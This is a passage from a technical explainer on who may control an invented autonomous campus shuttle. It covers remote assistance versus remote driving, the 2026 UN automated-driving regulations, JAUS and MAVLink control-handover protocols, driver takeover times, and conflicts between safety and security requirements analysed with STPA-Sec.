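Fisher and colleagues distinguish the level of autonomy from its *scope*, meaning how much functionality the autonomous part covers. In their example, one vacuum cleaner crosses a room and avoids obstacles, and a better model also schedules its cleaning to avoid disturbing anyone. The second has greater scope, even if both have the same level of autonomy. Increasing the scope can also lower the level, because a system with more to do may meet tasks that it can't do alone.

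With a wider scope, the shuttle's software might pick stops according to demand instead of following the fleet manager's timetable. The shuttle's SAE level would stay the same, because choosing a destination lies outside the dynamic driving task. But the software would be making a decision that the fleet manager used to make, so the fleet manager's row in the access matrix would need rewriting. If the software could also leave the loop to avoid roadworks, it might need a remote operator's advice on unfamiliar streets, and the university would have to decide what that operator may tell it to do.

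### Advising from a distance and driving from a distance

Most published definitions distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by who performs the dynamic driving task. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, provides for a "remote intervention operator" outside the vehicle. According to the regulation, as quoted by the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate (DGITM, 2024), this operator "shall not drive the fully automated vehicle", and the automated system continues the driving task.

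The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote assistance more narrowly, excluding driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention, but allowing the assistant to give the system revised goals or tasks. An SAE industry consortium also separates remote assistance from dispatching, which means choosing destinations and departure times. According to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, dispatching remains a different function even when the same person does both.

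A single remote desk may therefore need several sets of permissions. The operator could be allowed to recall the shuttle all day, to advise it only after it sends a request, and to steer it only while on shift and with a good video link. *Remote Operation of CAVs*, from the transport research company TRL, compares the industry's definitions and identifies three themes: where the operator is, what the operator does, and the authority or level of control that goes with each activity.

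Whether someone is steering is a good test for assigning permissions, but it doesn't reliably show how much harm a wrong instruction from them can do. Waymo's agent was only assisting when a one-word error led the car to pass the school bus. The university should restrict and log advice that can release the shuttle from a stop about as carefully as steering commands.

### The UN rules of June 2026

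On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved two regulations with matching technical content. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, under which regulators approve vehicle types before sale. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that countries recognise each other's approvals under the 1958 agreement, but each country must write a global technical regulation into its own law before it binds anyone.

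Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Russia and the United States, voted for the global regulation, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). For Regulation No. 185, the six-month period for objections in the United Nations notice runs from 30 July 2026, so the regulation takes effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the countries object. UN News expected entry into force in roughly a month, which can't be right for this regulation.

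The instruments cover what SAE calls Levels 3 to 5, but they sort automated features into two types by whether they need a fallback user. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, an ADSF-1 feature needs someone to resume control on request, and an ADSF-2 feature doesn't. Before an ADSF-1 feature hands over control, it must verify that the fallback user is ready. If nobody is available or nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, for instance by stopping on the shoulder.

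This readiness check is a condition on control authority, and its details are still disputed. In papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs for an October 2026 meeting, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council warned that readers could take the existing text to mean that the system must begin deactivating whenever a user asks. They want an ADSF-2 feature to begin deactivating only if it can assess the user as available to drive. They would also tighten the test for a "suitably engaged" user, who would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the transition.

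A person can be ready to drive without having permission, so a car thief who sits up straight and watches the road would pass the engagement test. The shuttle needs to check both who is asking for control (R3) and whether that person can drive right now (a readiness check).

Another October proposal would complicate applying R1, which allows at most one principal to hold control at any time. The automated system would gradually reduce its control as the user takes over, and could increase it again if the vehicle became unsafe. Both would influence the vehicle for a second or two, so the university would have to say which of them counts as the holder during that time.

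As Sandhu and colleagues describe, the instruments also require vehicles to support *remote termination* and to prevent reactivation until someone restores authorisation. Many buyers would regard this form of remote control as a threat. According to a British paper in the GlobalAutoRegs register, termination disables the automated features until somebody rescinds it. For a driverless shuttle, this is much the same as the remote shutdown that worried Ruter in Oslo. Remote termination is useful when, for example, a software defect affects every vehicle in a fleet, but the university has to know who can send the command and who can rescind it.

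Other remote roles are much less developed. Regulation No. 185 refers to "remote" 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The regulation uses both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", but a proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the drafters intended no difference between them. Both terms cover support for a system that continues to perform the entire driving task.

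The drafting group knew about these gaps. Its list of future work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) includes remote assistance, which the original versions don't address, and deactivation, for which the existing provisions need amendment or improvement. The British paper proposes agreeing on four categories (remote termination, fleet management, assistance and driving) and perhaps adding rules for what the vehicle does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request for final drafts of the next amendments by January 2029. A university that buys a shuttle before then will have to write its own rules for remote assistance.

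### Who is in charge on British roads and at sea

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. So if the attendant's job is to watch the road with a thumb on the hand controller, the shuttle isn't travelling autonomously in the legal sense, however capable its software is.

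The Act recognises two arrangements. In one, a *user-in-charge* sits in the vehicle in a position to control it but isn't controlling it. They are generally not answerable for how the vehicle drives itself, but must take over after a "transition demand". In the other, there is no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator is generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the journey. The operator is typically a company, so the university would still need R3 to specify which of the company's employees may use the controls.

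Overseeing a vehicle and driving it remotely are also different activities for licensing purposes. The Law Commission (2023), which advises the government on law reform, discussed a separate licence for organisations that drive vehicles remotely and how to limit its overlap with the licence for no-user-in-charge operators. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

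Shipping regulators have put a person in charge at every level of autonomy. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, used four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed its rules: a crewed ship with some automated processes, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, a remotely controlled ship without them, and a fully autonomous ship.

In 2023 a joint working group of IMO committees agreed that a human master should be responsible for an autonomous ship whatever its degree of autonomy. The master need not be on board but should have the means to intervene when necessary. As of June 2025, the IMO planned a voluntary code for May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032.

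Even a ferry that needed no help would thus have a master with the means to take over, while a car with an ADSF-2 feature needs no fallback user.

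## How does control pass from one party to another?

R3 specifies who may take over from the driving software, but not what happens when the remote operator wants control that the attendant already has, or when the person in control stops responding. Suppose the attendant is using the hand controller to drive slowly around a parked van when the remote operator notices a cyclist on the video and also tries to steer. The shuttle needs a procedure that picks one of them, informs the other and never lets both drive at once.

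### The JAUS state machine

JAUS (Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems) is a family of standards for the messages that unmanned vehicles, their components and their control stations exchange. SAE International's *JAUS Core Service Set* (2015) defines eight basic services, one of which, Access Control, manages "preemptable exclusive control for safety critical operations". Only one client has control at a time, and a client with higher authority can take it away. SAE issued the standard in 2008 and last reaffirmed it in 2015. The design is old, but it is small enough for a person to read in full and for a computer to check exhaustively before the shuttle enters service.

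The service is always in one of two states, controlled or not controlled. It stores the address of the client in control and two numbers called *authority codes*. The default code, which the integrator sets in advance, is the minimum that a client needs to gain control. The current code belongs to the client in control. Codes run from 0 to 255, with 255 the highest, according to *Message SetAuthority* (2019), part of a reference that the software company OpenJAUS publishes with SAE's permission.

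The transition table in OpenJAUS's *AccessControl* comes down to these rules:

| State | Event | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not controlled | A client requests control | Its code is at least the default | It gains control |
| Not controlled | A client requests control | Its code is below the default | Refusal for insufficient authority |
| Controlled | Another client requests control | Its code is above the current code | It gains control, and the service notifies the client that lost it |
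| Controlled | Another client requests control | Its code is equal to or below the current code | Refusal for insufficient authority |
| Controlled | The holder requests control again | Its code is at least the default | It keeps control, and the timer restarts |
| Controlled | The holder requests control again | Its code is below the default | It loses control |
| Controlled | The holder releases control | None | Not controlled |
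| Controlled | The timer runs out | None | Not controlled |

The published table gives only the names of its conditions, such as `isCurrentAuthorityLess`. The reading above fits OpenJAUS's accompanying explanation that the service always grants control to the highest-authority client requesting it.

A requester's code need only equal the default, but it must exceed the current controller's code to pre-empt them. If two remote operators both have code 100, whoever asks first keeps control, and their desks can't keep taking the shuttle from each other. But if the outgoing operator goes home at the end of a shift without releasing control, and the desk keeps renewing it automatically, the incoming operator can't take over. Because each renewal is a request, the shuttle could check the roster every time and refuse the outgoing operator's next renewal.

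The renewal rule has a more serious gap, because the service compares the holder's new code only with the default. A remote operator who gained control with 100 could renew with 200, and the service would then refuse the attendant's 150. The standard expects each client to send its assigned code, but nothing in the table enforces this.

The description also conflicts with R2, which lets the shuttle execute driving commands only from the holder. In the description, commands from other clients are "ignored unless from a client with higher authority". Read literally, this would let the attendant steer while the operator still had control. The university should specify that a client with higher authority must first request and receive control.

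### A takeover, step by step

Suppose the default code is 50, the remote operator has 100 and the attendant has 150. The timeout is three seconds, and whoever has control renews it every second.

| Time (s) | Event | Comparison | Outcome | Holder afterwards | Current code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operator requests control | 100 is at least 50 | Accepted | Operator | 100 |
| 20 | Attendant requests control | 150 is above 100 | Accepted; the operator's desk receives a notice | Attendant | 150 |
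| 22 | Operator requests control | 100 is not above 150 | Refused | Attendant | 150 |
| 30 | Attendant's last renewal arrives, then the hand controller's radio fails | 150 is at least 50 | Accepted | Attendant | 150 |
| 33 | Timer runs out | None | Control lapses | Nobody | 50 |
| 34 | Operator requests control | 100 is at least 50 | Accepted | Operator | 100 |

The service followed its rules at every step, but the last few seconds could still be dangerous. From second 30 to second 33, the attendant officially has control, but no command from the hand controller can get through. At second 33, the service sends a notice of release over the failed link. At second 34, the operator can drive the shuttle, while the attendant may be standing in front of it, believing the hand controller still works.

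If the radio recovers at second 36, the attendant's request for control pre-empts the operator, perhaps halfway through a turn. A poor radio link could switch control between the two every few seconds. It would be sensible to require that the shuttle stop after a timeout, and that nobody move it until the operator and the attendant have spoken to each other or somebody has checked that the surrounding area is clear.

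The driving software needs a code too. If its code were exactly 50, it could gain control whenever nobody else had it, and either person could pre-empt it. But it could also start moving by itself at second 33, so the standstill rule must also apply to the software.

### What the table leaves to the rest of the shuttle

According to OpenJAUS's *Message RequestControl* (2019), a request has a single field, the authority code, which the sender fills in. A program on the shuttle's network that sends 255 therefore outranks everyone, unless another component checks whether it is entitled to that number. The shuttle's enforcement point is responsible for this check. It should identify the sender from its credentials, look up the sender's role and shift, and work out the code itself, ignoring the number in the message. This would also close the gap in the renewal rule.

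The table also doesn't cover whether the vehicle is in a fit state for a takeover. The Access Control service has two nested states, "Available" and "NotAvailable", but the standard leaves the transitions between them to the services built on top of it. OpenJAUS covers standby, shutdown and emergency in a separate entry for the Management service. The university therefore has to decide whether a remote operator may take over at 20 km/h on the public road or must wait until the shuttle has stopped.

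A request for control also doesn't show that the new holder is ready. The service would accept a request from a desk where the video is frozen or the operator is still reading an email, and the shuttle would then have a holder who couldn't see the road.

R1 allows only one holder of control, and an Access Control service can register only one because it stores a single address. But a client requests control of a particular component, so if steering and brakes each run their own service, the attendant could take the steering while the operator still has the brakes. The shuttle should have one service for everything that moves it, or a rule that control of its components is always transferred together.

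### MAVLink asks the current holder

MAVLink, a protocol for messages between drones and their ground control stations, has two procedures for changing the controlling station. In the older one, which is in MAVLink's common message set, a station sends a request with a passkey of up to 25 characters. The drone either accepts or gives one of three reasons for refusing: the passkey is wrong, the drone doesn't support the encryption method, or it is already under control. The first station to take control therefore keeps it until that station releases the drone, and this procedure has no message for requesting the release.

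Unlike a JAUS code, the passkey shows that the sender knows a secret. But the only version MAVLink defines sends the passkey as plain text, and the documentation reserves the other version numbers for future hashing or encryption. It also advises stations to try the safest method first and move to less safe ones if the drone reports a mismatch. An attacker who could forge that report might therefore cause a station to send its passkey unencrypted. In November 2026 the message was still in the common set and was not marked as replaced, although several nearby messages were.

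The newer procedure lets the current holder decide. As MAVLink's *Dialect* describes it, a station that takes control chooses whether the drone should grant later requests automatically or ask first. If the drone has to ask, a handover works like this:

1. The new station requests control.
2. The drone rejects the request and forwards it to the station in control.
3. The pilot there ignores it, releases control, or allows a takeover.
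4. If the pilot allows a takeover, the new station has ten seconds to request control again. After that the permission lapses.

The drone broadcasts a status message that gives the number of the station in control and whether a takeover is allowed. It sends this about once a second and whenever control changes, so every station can see who is flying. This would have helped in the shuttle's trace, although a broadcast can't reach a hand controller whose radio has failed. The new request has no passkey and identifies the station only by number, so proof of identity has to come from somewhere else. Under MAVLink, the two pilots are also expected to arrange the safe handover "offline", for example by talking to each other.

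In November 2026 both new messages were still marked "work in progress", with a warning not to use them in stable production systems. They had changed considerably since December 2025, when MAVLink provided for a single controlling station. The later version adds a mode in which several stations may send most commands but only one may fly manually. A university that adopted this mode would have to rewrite R1, because a second station might change the vehicle's route without using the manual controls. A contract that requires "MAVLink operator control" should specify the version.

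### Priority or consent

JAUS settles a dispute over control by priority, whereas MAVLink's newer procedure can let the current holder decide. Priority works even when the holder has fainted, has made a bad mistake or is an intruder. But it can interrupt someone mid-manoeuvre, and the person with the highest code may not have the best view. It also makes the highest code the most valuable one to steal.

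Requiring the holder's consent prevents surprise takeovers, because the holder knows that a change is coming and can finish the turn first. However, a holder who can't or won't answer blocks everyone else for as long as the link stays up. In MAVLink, a request counts as refused if the holder doesn't answer within a time set by the requesting station, between 3 and 60 seconds. A ground station sends its regular "heartbeat" messages even when nobody is at it, so an unattended station can keep control of a drone.

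The shuttle doesn't have to apply the same rule to every pair of principals:

| Holder | Principal who wants control | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Attendant | Immediate takeover |
| Driving software | On-shift remote operator | Takeover at standstill, with live video |
| Remote operator | Attendant | Immediate takeover, with an alarm at the desk |
| Attendant | On-shift remote operator | Attendant's consent; without an answer, the shuttle stops before the operator takes over |
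| Attendant or remote operator | Driving software | The holder releases control, and the software confirms that it can drive |

The attendant has priority because someone on board can see the passengers and the road without relying on a radio link. This is a judgement about one slow vehicle with a trained attendant. Giving priority to whoever is on board would be a bad rule for a shuttle without an attendant, where any passenger could pick up the hand controller.

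The weak point is that a thief with the attendant's hand controller would have priority over the operator and could refuse every request. The university must therefore be able to cancel the hand controller's credentials and stop the shuttle. If the enforcement point checks credentials at each renewal, the thief loses control within seconds of the cancellation. Nobody needs consent to stop the shuttle, since R4 already gives every passenger that right.

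### How long does a person need?

The system can also start the handover, at a time when the person may not be paying attention. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers this case for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control the speed of a car on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It wouldn't apply to the campus shuttle, which shares its road with pedestrians, but its procedure is a useful model.

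When the system reaches an event that it can't handle, such as the motorway exit, roadworks or missing lane markings, it issues a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take over. It also switches off whatever the driver was watching on the car's own screens. The system keeps driving during this *transition phase*. If the driver doesn't resume control, it performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which may end in an emergency lane, on the hard shoulder or in the car's own lane. The system must usually wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, except in a severe failure. The regulation gives the driver priority, since the driver can override the system at any time.

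GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if they already have approval under the new UN regulation on automated driving.

Whether ten seconds is enough depends on the person. Zhang and colleagues (2019) meta-analysed 129 studies of takeover time, the time between the request and the driver's first deliberate action. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) report in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that the mean times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

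The upper end of that range depends on one result. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reused the data, and its dataset of 520 takeover times contained only one value above 8.7 seconds, which the researchers removed as an outlier. Ten seconds is less generous than this might make it seem, because each value is the mean for a group of drivers under one set of conditions, and the slowest drivers took longer. Liang and colleagues point out that the distributions typically have a long tail of slow responders, and they warn against designing for the average.

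At 20 km/h the shuttle covers about 15 metres in 2.72 seconds, 48 metres in 8.7 seconds and 110 metres in 19.79 seconds. The attendant's reaction time matters much less if the shuttle slows down as soon as it signals for help.

Takeover times also vary widely with conditions. In one experiment in the review, undistracted young drivers took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. In another, among drivers who were reading, the young took 3.61 seconds and the old 4.33, although the first experiment found no significant effect of age. Real cars can also give different results from simulators. In 1,143 takeovers of real cars from four manufacturers, the mean time for each manufacturer was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

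Drivers given more warning generally respond more slowly but drive better afterwards, up to a point. If the request to take over comes far too early, they may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose a variable time limit, made up of the predicted takeover time and a buffer. This is promising but not easy to put in a contract, because a tester would have to assess the prediction as well as the delay. The university could set a fixed minimum and let the supplier extend it.

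Some systems on the road give far less warning. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars that reached the limits of their steering systems issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. Both figures are shorter than the fastest mean in the meta-analysis, so a driver who waited for the request would probably have responded too late.

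Takeover time also ends at the first movement of the wheel or pedal, which may come before the driver understands the situation. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier work showing that mental load and understanding of the scene also affect takeover quality. A quick grab at the hand controller is therefore weak evidence that the attendant is ready.

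These measurements are of drivers in their seats. A remote operator who was just looking after another shuttle has to work out from a screen which vehicle sent the request, where it is and what is around it. The ten seconds of Regulation No. 157 may be too short for that. The suggested rules therefore require the shuttle to stop before a remote operator takes over, so that the operator can take a minute to look around. The desk could also require the operator to confirm something specific, such as which side the obstacle is on, before it enables the steering wheel.

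### When the link drops or nobody answers

A holder that goes silent loses control when a timeout expires, but the vehicle may need to react sooner. If the remote operator is driving the shuttle at 15 km/h when the link fails, it travels 12.5 metres during the three-second timeout. Active-IST, a software implementation of JAUS, sets the timeout in whole seconds, so even a one-second timeout would allow about four metres of travel.

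The university should therefore specify two time limits. If no new driving command arrives for 0.3 seconds, the shuttle starts to brake, having travelled a little over one metre in that time. If none arrives for three seconds, the holder also loses control. A brief radio dropout then slows the shuttle but does not change who holds control. The right limits depend on the radio network, because a limit that is too short would make the shuttle brake too often.

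Losing the link matters much less when the driving software has control and the remote operator only gives advice. A shuttle that can finish its loop without help could continue to the next stop and wait there. If it was already waiting for advice, it should stay where it is and never treat the lack of a reply as permission to go.

MAVLink's newer procedure has a rule for lost links that wasn't in the December 2025 version. When every controlling station has disconnected, the drone carries out its failsafe action for a lost ground station and announces that nobody has control. The drone counts as connected while any controlling station remains, which prevents an unnecessary failsafe when one of several drops out briefly. But if the station that drops out is the only one allowed to fly manually, the drone could remain "connected" with nobody able to steer it. The shuttle should count as connected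 only while it has a link to the current holder.

A link monitor cannot detect that a person has stopped paying attention, because the equipment keeps sending messages without them. Train drivers have long had to keep pressing a pedal or handle for this reason. The attendant's hand controller could work the same way, so that letting go brakes the shuttle at once, and the remote desk could require a hand on the wheel before it renews control.

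If the attendant doesn't answer a request from the driving software, the shuttle should slow down, stop and call the remote operator. If the operator doesn't answer either, the shuttle should stay stopped with its hazard lights on, let the passengers open the doors and alert the fleet manager, who can send someone.

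## What happens when a security requirement and a safety requirement conflict?

A shuttle that stops and waits because nobody answers may block a fire engine. The rules that prevent strangers from moving the shuttle then also prevent the firefighters from moving it.

Two requirements conflict when some sequence of events leaves the shuttle with no action that satisfies both. An exemption for one small program resolved the conflict between R2 and R4 over who may send a braking command. The four conflicts below are harder to resolve. The shuttle is invented, and so are the times and figures in these examples.

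| Situation | Safety requirement | Security requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Any passenger can stop the shuttle (R4) | Nobody without authority can take the shuttle out of service |
| Failed logins | The on-shift remote operator can take over within 30 seconds of a call for help | Each failed login doubles the wait before the next attempt |
| Rescue | Rescue workers can open the doors and move the shuttle | Only the attendant can open the doors from outside, and only the attendant or an on-shift remote operator can take over (R3) |
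| Software update | The shuttle carries passengers only with software that the safety assessor has examined | Once a fix exists, the shuttle carries no passengers while attackers can still exploit the flaw |

### A stop button that anyone can press

Suppose a student presses the stop button as a joke. R4 requires the shuttle to stop, but the student has no authority to take it out of service. The shuttle must begin stopping within one second, which is too little time to check whether the emergency is real.

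A precedence rule resolves this conflict in favour of stopping, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes a few minutes, whereas ignoring a real emergency could kill someone. The university can therefore let passengers, the attendant, the remote operator and the driving software all stop the shuttle. After a passenger stops it, only the attendant or the on-shift remote operator may restart it, and only after checking the doors and the road.

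The drawback is that a bored passenger can stop the shuttle repeatedly. If each check takes two minutes, fifteen false alarms interrupt service for half an hour. Restricting who may restart the shuttle makes each interruption longer, especially when the attendant is off sick and the remote operator is busy with another vehicle.

A shuttle should accept a stop request without credentials from a button but not from a radio message. Someone who presses a button has to be on board, can stop only one shuttle, and does so in front of other passengers. If shuttles obeyed stop messages from anyone on the network, one person could halt the whole fleet. Remote stop commands therefore need credentials, so a bystander who sees smoke under the shuttle has to phone the control room and rely on someone answering.

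### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The precedence rule assumes that a stationary shuttle is safer than a moving one, but a stopped vehicle can block emergency services. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, describes a robotaxi in Austin that froze and blocked an ambulance until a police officer drove the robotaxi away. In July 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, wrote to robotaxi operators about driverless cars that had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. In the letter, which Stumpf quotes in *'Public Trust Is Earned'*, the regulator told the companies that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases".

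The worst place for the shuttle to stop on the campus loop is the public road. R4 allows it ten seconds to reach a standstill after it begins to brake. If it brakes evenly over ten seconds from 20 km/h, it travels about 28 metres, enough to roll clear of a two-lane road. But a passenger with a coat caught in the door could be dragged that far. The shuttle should therefore roll clear only when it is already on the road and brake firmly everywhere else, and the university has to accept that a trapped passenger is worse off on the road.

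Somebody must also be able to move a stopped shuttle. The UN rules let a vehicle in trouble bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", but a British paper from September 2026 in the GlobalAutoRegs register lists as open questions how to define that condition and what the vehicle must do after reaching it. The university could set its own time limit for somebody to start moving the shuttle, such as one minute on the public road and ten minutes elsewhere.

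### An operator who can't log in

The rule on failed logins resembles the PRISSMA requirement that each failure lengthen the wait before the next attempt. Suppose the first failure causes a five-second wait and each further failure doubles it. The shuttle requests help because it is blocking an ambulance. The remote operator, in a hurry, mistypes the password four times and has to wait 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds. The operator can't make a fifth attempt for at least 75 seconds, but the safety requirement allows only 30.

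An attacker can cause the same delay on purpose by entering wrong passwords for the operator's account until the system locks the operator out.

Most of this conflict disappears if the operator logs in at the start of the shift and only has to touch a badge to the desk when the shuttle calls. Wrong passwords typed at another computer should not affect a desk where the operator has already logged in. But anyone who finds the badge beside the keyboard during a break can drive the shuttle, so the lock on the control-room door matters more.

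The university could also cap the wait at ten seconds, but an attacker could then try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. Trying all six-digit codes would take about 116 days. A cap is reasonable only with long passwords and an alarm that goes off well before an attacker could try them all.

For the remaining cases, the university can provide *emergency access*, which allows a person who fails the normal check to use a short list of actions that reduce risk. The shuttle records every use. From a locked desk, the operator could switch on the hazard lights, speak to the passengers and command the shuttle to stop, but not steer. The shuttle would still use the desk's own certificate to verify that these commands came from the control room.

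None of those actions gets the shuttle out of the ambulance's way. To move it, the fleet manager could put an off-shift colleague on the roster for fifteen minutes, which would also help when the operator on duty has fainted. This power makes the fleet manager's login more valuable to a thief. Someone also has to read the emergency records the next morning, or staff will soon use emergency access whenever the normal login is inconvenient.

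### Rescue workers at a locked door

Suppose an autonomous shuttle has hit a bollard, the attendant is unconscious, and smoke is coming from the battery compartment. A firefighter wants to open the doors and move the shuttle away from a building, but the security requirement doesn't allow the firefighter to do either.

The conflict over the doors is the easier one to resolve. The university can specify an outside handle behind a breakable panel that releases the doors mechanically, without electricity, a login or a speed reading. Pulling the handle should also cut power to the motor and, if the computer still works, add an entry to the log. A thief can open the doors this way too, but won't be able to drive the shuttle away.

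Moving the shuttle is harder, since the university can't keep a current list of every police officer and firefighter who might turn up. UN drafters face the same difficulty. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation*, a British paper of 29 April 2026, proposes the guidance on road-safety agents, which would accept remote intervention or driving by the agent. (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the vehicle standards forum.) The paper's examples of an agent's instructions include pulling over, giving way, moving out of the way and avoiding a particular road. An agent might give them through lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs.

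If the automated feature has a fallback user, the vehicle may respond by handing control to that person. A later proposal in the GlobalAutoRegs register would make it appropriate for the driving system to switch itself off so that somebody else can comply.

A competing change request would delete the two examples of remote intervention and make the driving system responsible for responding to instructions as well as detecting them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the rationale is that remote intervention is already a topic for the next phase of the rules and shouldn't enter the guidance before then.

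There are safety arguments both for making the driving system respond by itself and for letting a remote operator intervene. A system that responds by itself doesn't depend on a radio link or an available operator, but a system is most likely to need a person when it has misread the scene. If the university relies on a remote operator here, it must show that the arrangement works. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) requires the safety demonstration to include remote intervention whenever the system needs it to operate safely.

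The guidance is unfinished. According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary, it would add no obligations to the regulations it explains. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records that in September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles arranged for its parent forum to consider the guidance in November and possibly adopt it in March 2027.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted binding rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that responders must also have access to manual override systems.

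The Californian rules also give officials narrow authority over vehicles they can't see. An official can send the manufacturer a message that marks an area to avoid. Inside Global Tech reports that the manufacturer must then direct its fleet, within two minutes, to leave the area and stay out. It also reports that the vehicle must have a two-way voice device. The message lets the official clear a street but not steer a car. A forged message could also clear a street, so the manufacturer has to verify who sent it.

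The shuttle could combine these ideas. Any officer may stop it with a hand signal. To move it, an officer would speak to the remote operator through the voice device. The operator would look at the video, then unlock the hand controller for ten minutes, limited to walking pace. The university would have to add this exception to R3. A prankster in a yellow jacket could still stop the shuttle, but would have to convince the operator before driving it.

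The scheme fails if the radio link fails, as it might in a large fire. The university could keep a physical override key at the fire station for this case. Someone may eventually copy the key, so when it is used the shuttle should sound an alarm and go no faster than walking pace. This fallback doesn't work for a shuttle without manual controls. In defining when a vehicle is immobilised, California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* treats manual intervention as driving by a person for vehicles with manual controls, and as support from a remote driver for vehicles without them.

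### A security fix that nobody has assessed

On Monday the manufacturer learns that attackers can forge steering commands from the remote desk, and by Tuesday it has a fix. The safety assessor needs three weeks to examine the new software. During those weeks, running the old software violates the security requirement, and running the new software violates the safety requirement. The university could satisfy both requirements by cancelling the service and keeping the shuttle parked in the depot.

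If the operator wants to keep the system running, neither a security-first rule nor a safety-first rule is attractive. Installing the fix at once risks a new fault in the software that steers and brakes. Waiting leaves a known vulnerability open for three weeks, during which attackers may learn about it from the manufacturer's announcement.

A *degraded mode* is a reduced way of operating that the assessor has examined in advance. For this flaw, the shuttle would ignore all steering commands from outside, drive at no more than 10 km/h and carry an attendant on every trip. The old software then satisfies both requirements, provided that the switch for remote driving blocks the forged commands. A tester has to check this, because a switch that only hides the steering wheel on the operator's screen would still let those commands through.

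The university pays for the assessment of a mode it may never use. At 10 km/h the two-kilometre loop takes twelve minutes instead of six, excluding stops, so the shuttle carries about half as many people. A stuck shuttle also has to wait for the attendant, since the operator can't drive it. The manufacturer can shorten the process by keeping the radio software separate from the driving software, so that a fix to one leaves the other unchanged and the assessor has less to examine. Whether the regulator must also re-approve the vehicle is a separate question.

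### Finding conflicts on paper

These conflicts are easy to see when the two requirements are side by side in a table, but in many projects they are in different documents. Safety engineers perform a *hazard analysis*, which starts from malfunctions and identifies the harm that could follow. Security engineers perform a *threat analysis*, which starts from attackers and identifies what they might do. If the safety team requires a stop button that always works and the security team requires protection against malicious stops, the conflict can go unnoticed until the shuttle is on the road.

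Several methods combine safety and security analysis. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes SAHARA, which combines the carmakers' usual hazard analysis with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack such as impersonation and tampering. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) classes SAHARA as a method that extends an existing safety technique component by component. Other methods start from the whole system and focus on how its parts interact.

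STPA-Sec belongs to the second group. It extends STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a safety method by Nancy Leveson, who argued that modern products can cause accidents through design flaws even when no part breaks. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) describes the procedure. Analysts model who controls what, identify the control actions that could lead to a hazard, and then look for the causes. William Young and Leveson added security by including attacks among those causes.

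Take the control action "brake to a standstill". STPA asks how an action could be unsafe in four ways:

| Problem with the action | Result on the shuttle | Cause without an attacker | Cause with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | The shuttle drags a passenger caught in the door | Corrosion in the button | A vandal glues the button |
| It happens in the wrong situation | The shuttle blocks an ambulance on the public road | The software mistakes steam for an obstacle | A prankster presses the button |
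| It happens too late | The shuttle hits a pedestrian | The computer has too much to do | A flood of radio messages overloads the computer |
| It ends too soon | The brakes release while the shuttle is rolling | The speed sensor sticks at zero | An intruder falsifies the speed |

Each row leads to a constraint that applies whatever the cause. From the last row, the analysts might require the shuttle to keep braking until two independent sensors show that it has stopped. This protects against both a worn sensor and an intruder who can falsify only one sensor's readings. The causes still matter when choosing mechanisms, because a second sensor of the same make may wear out at a different time but will probably have the same security flaw.

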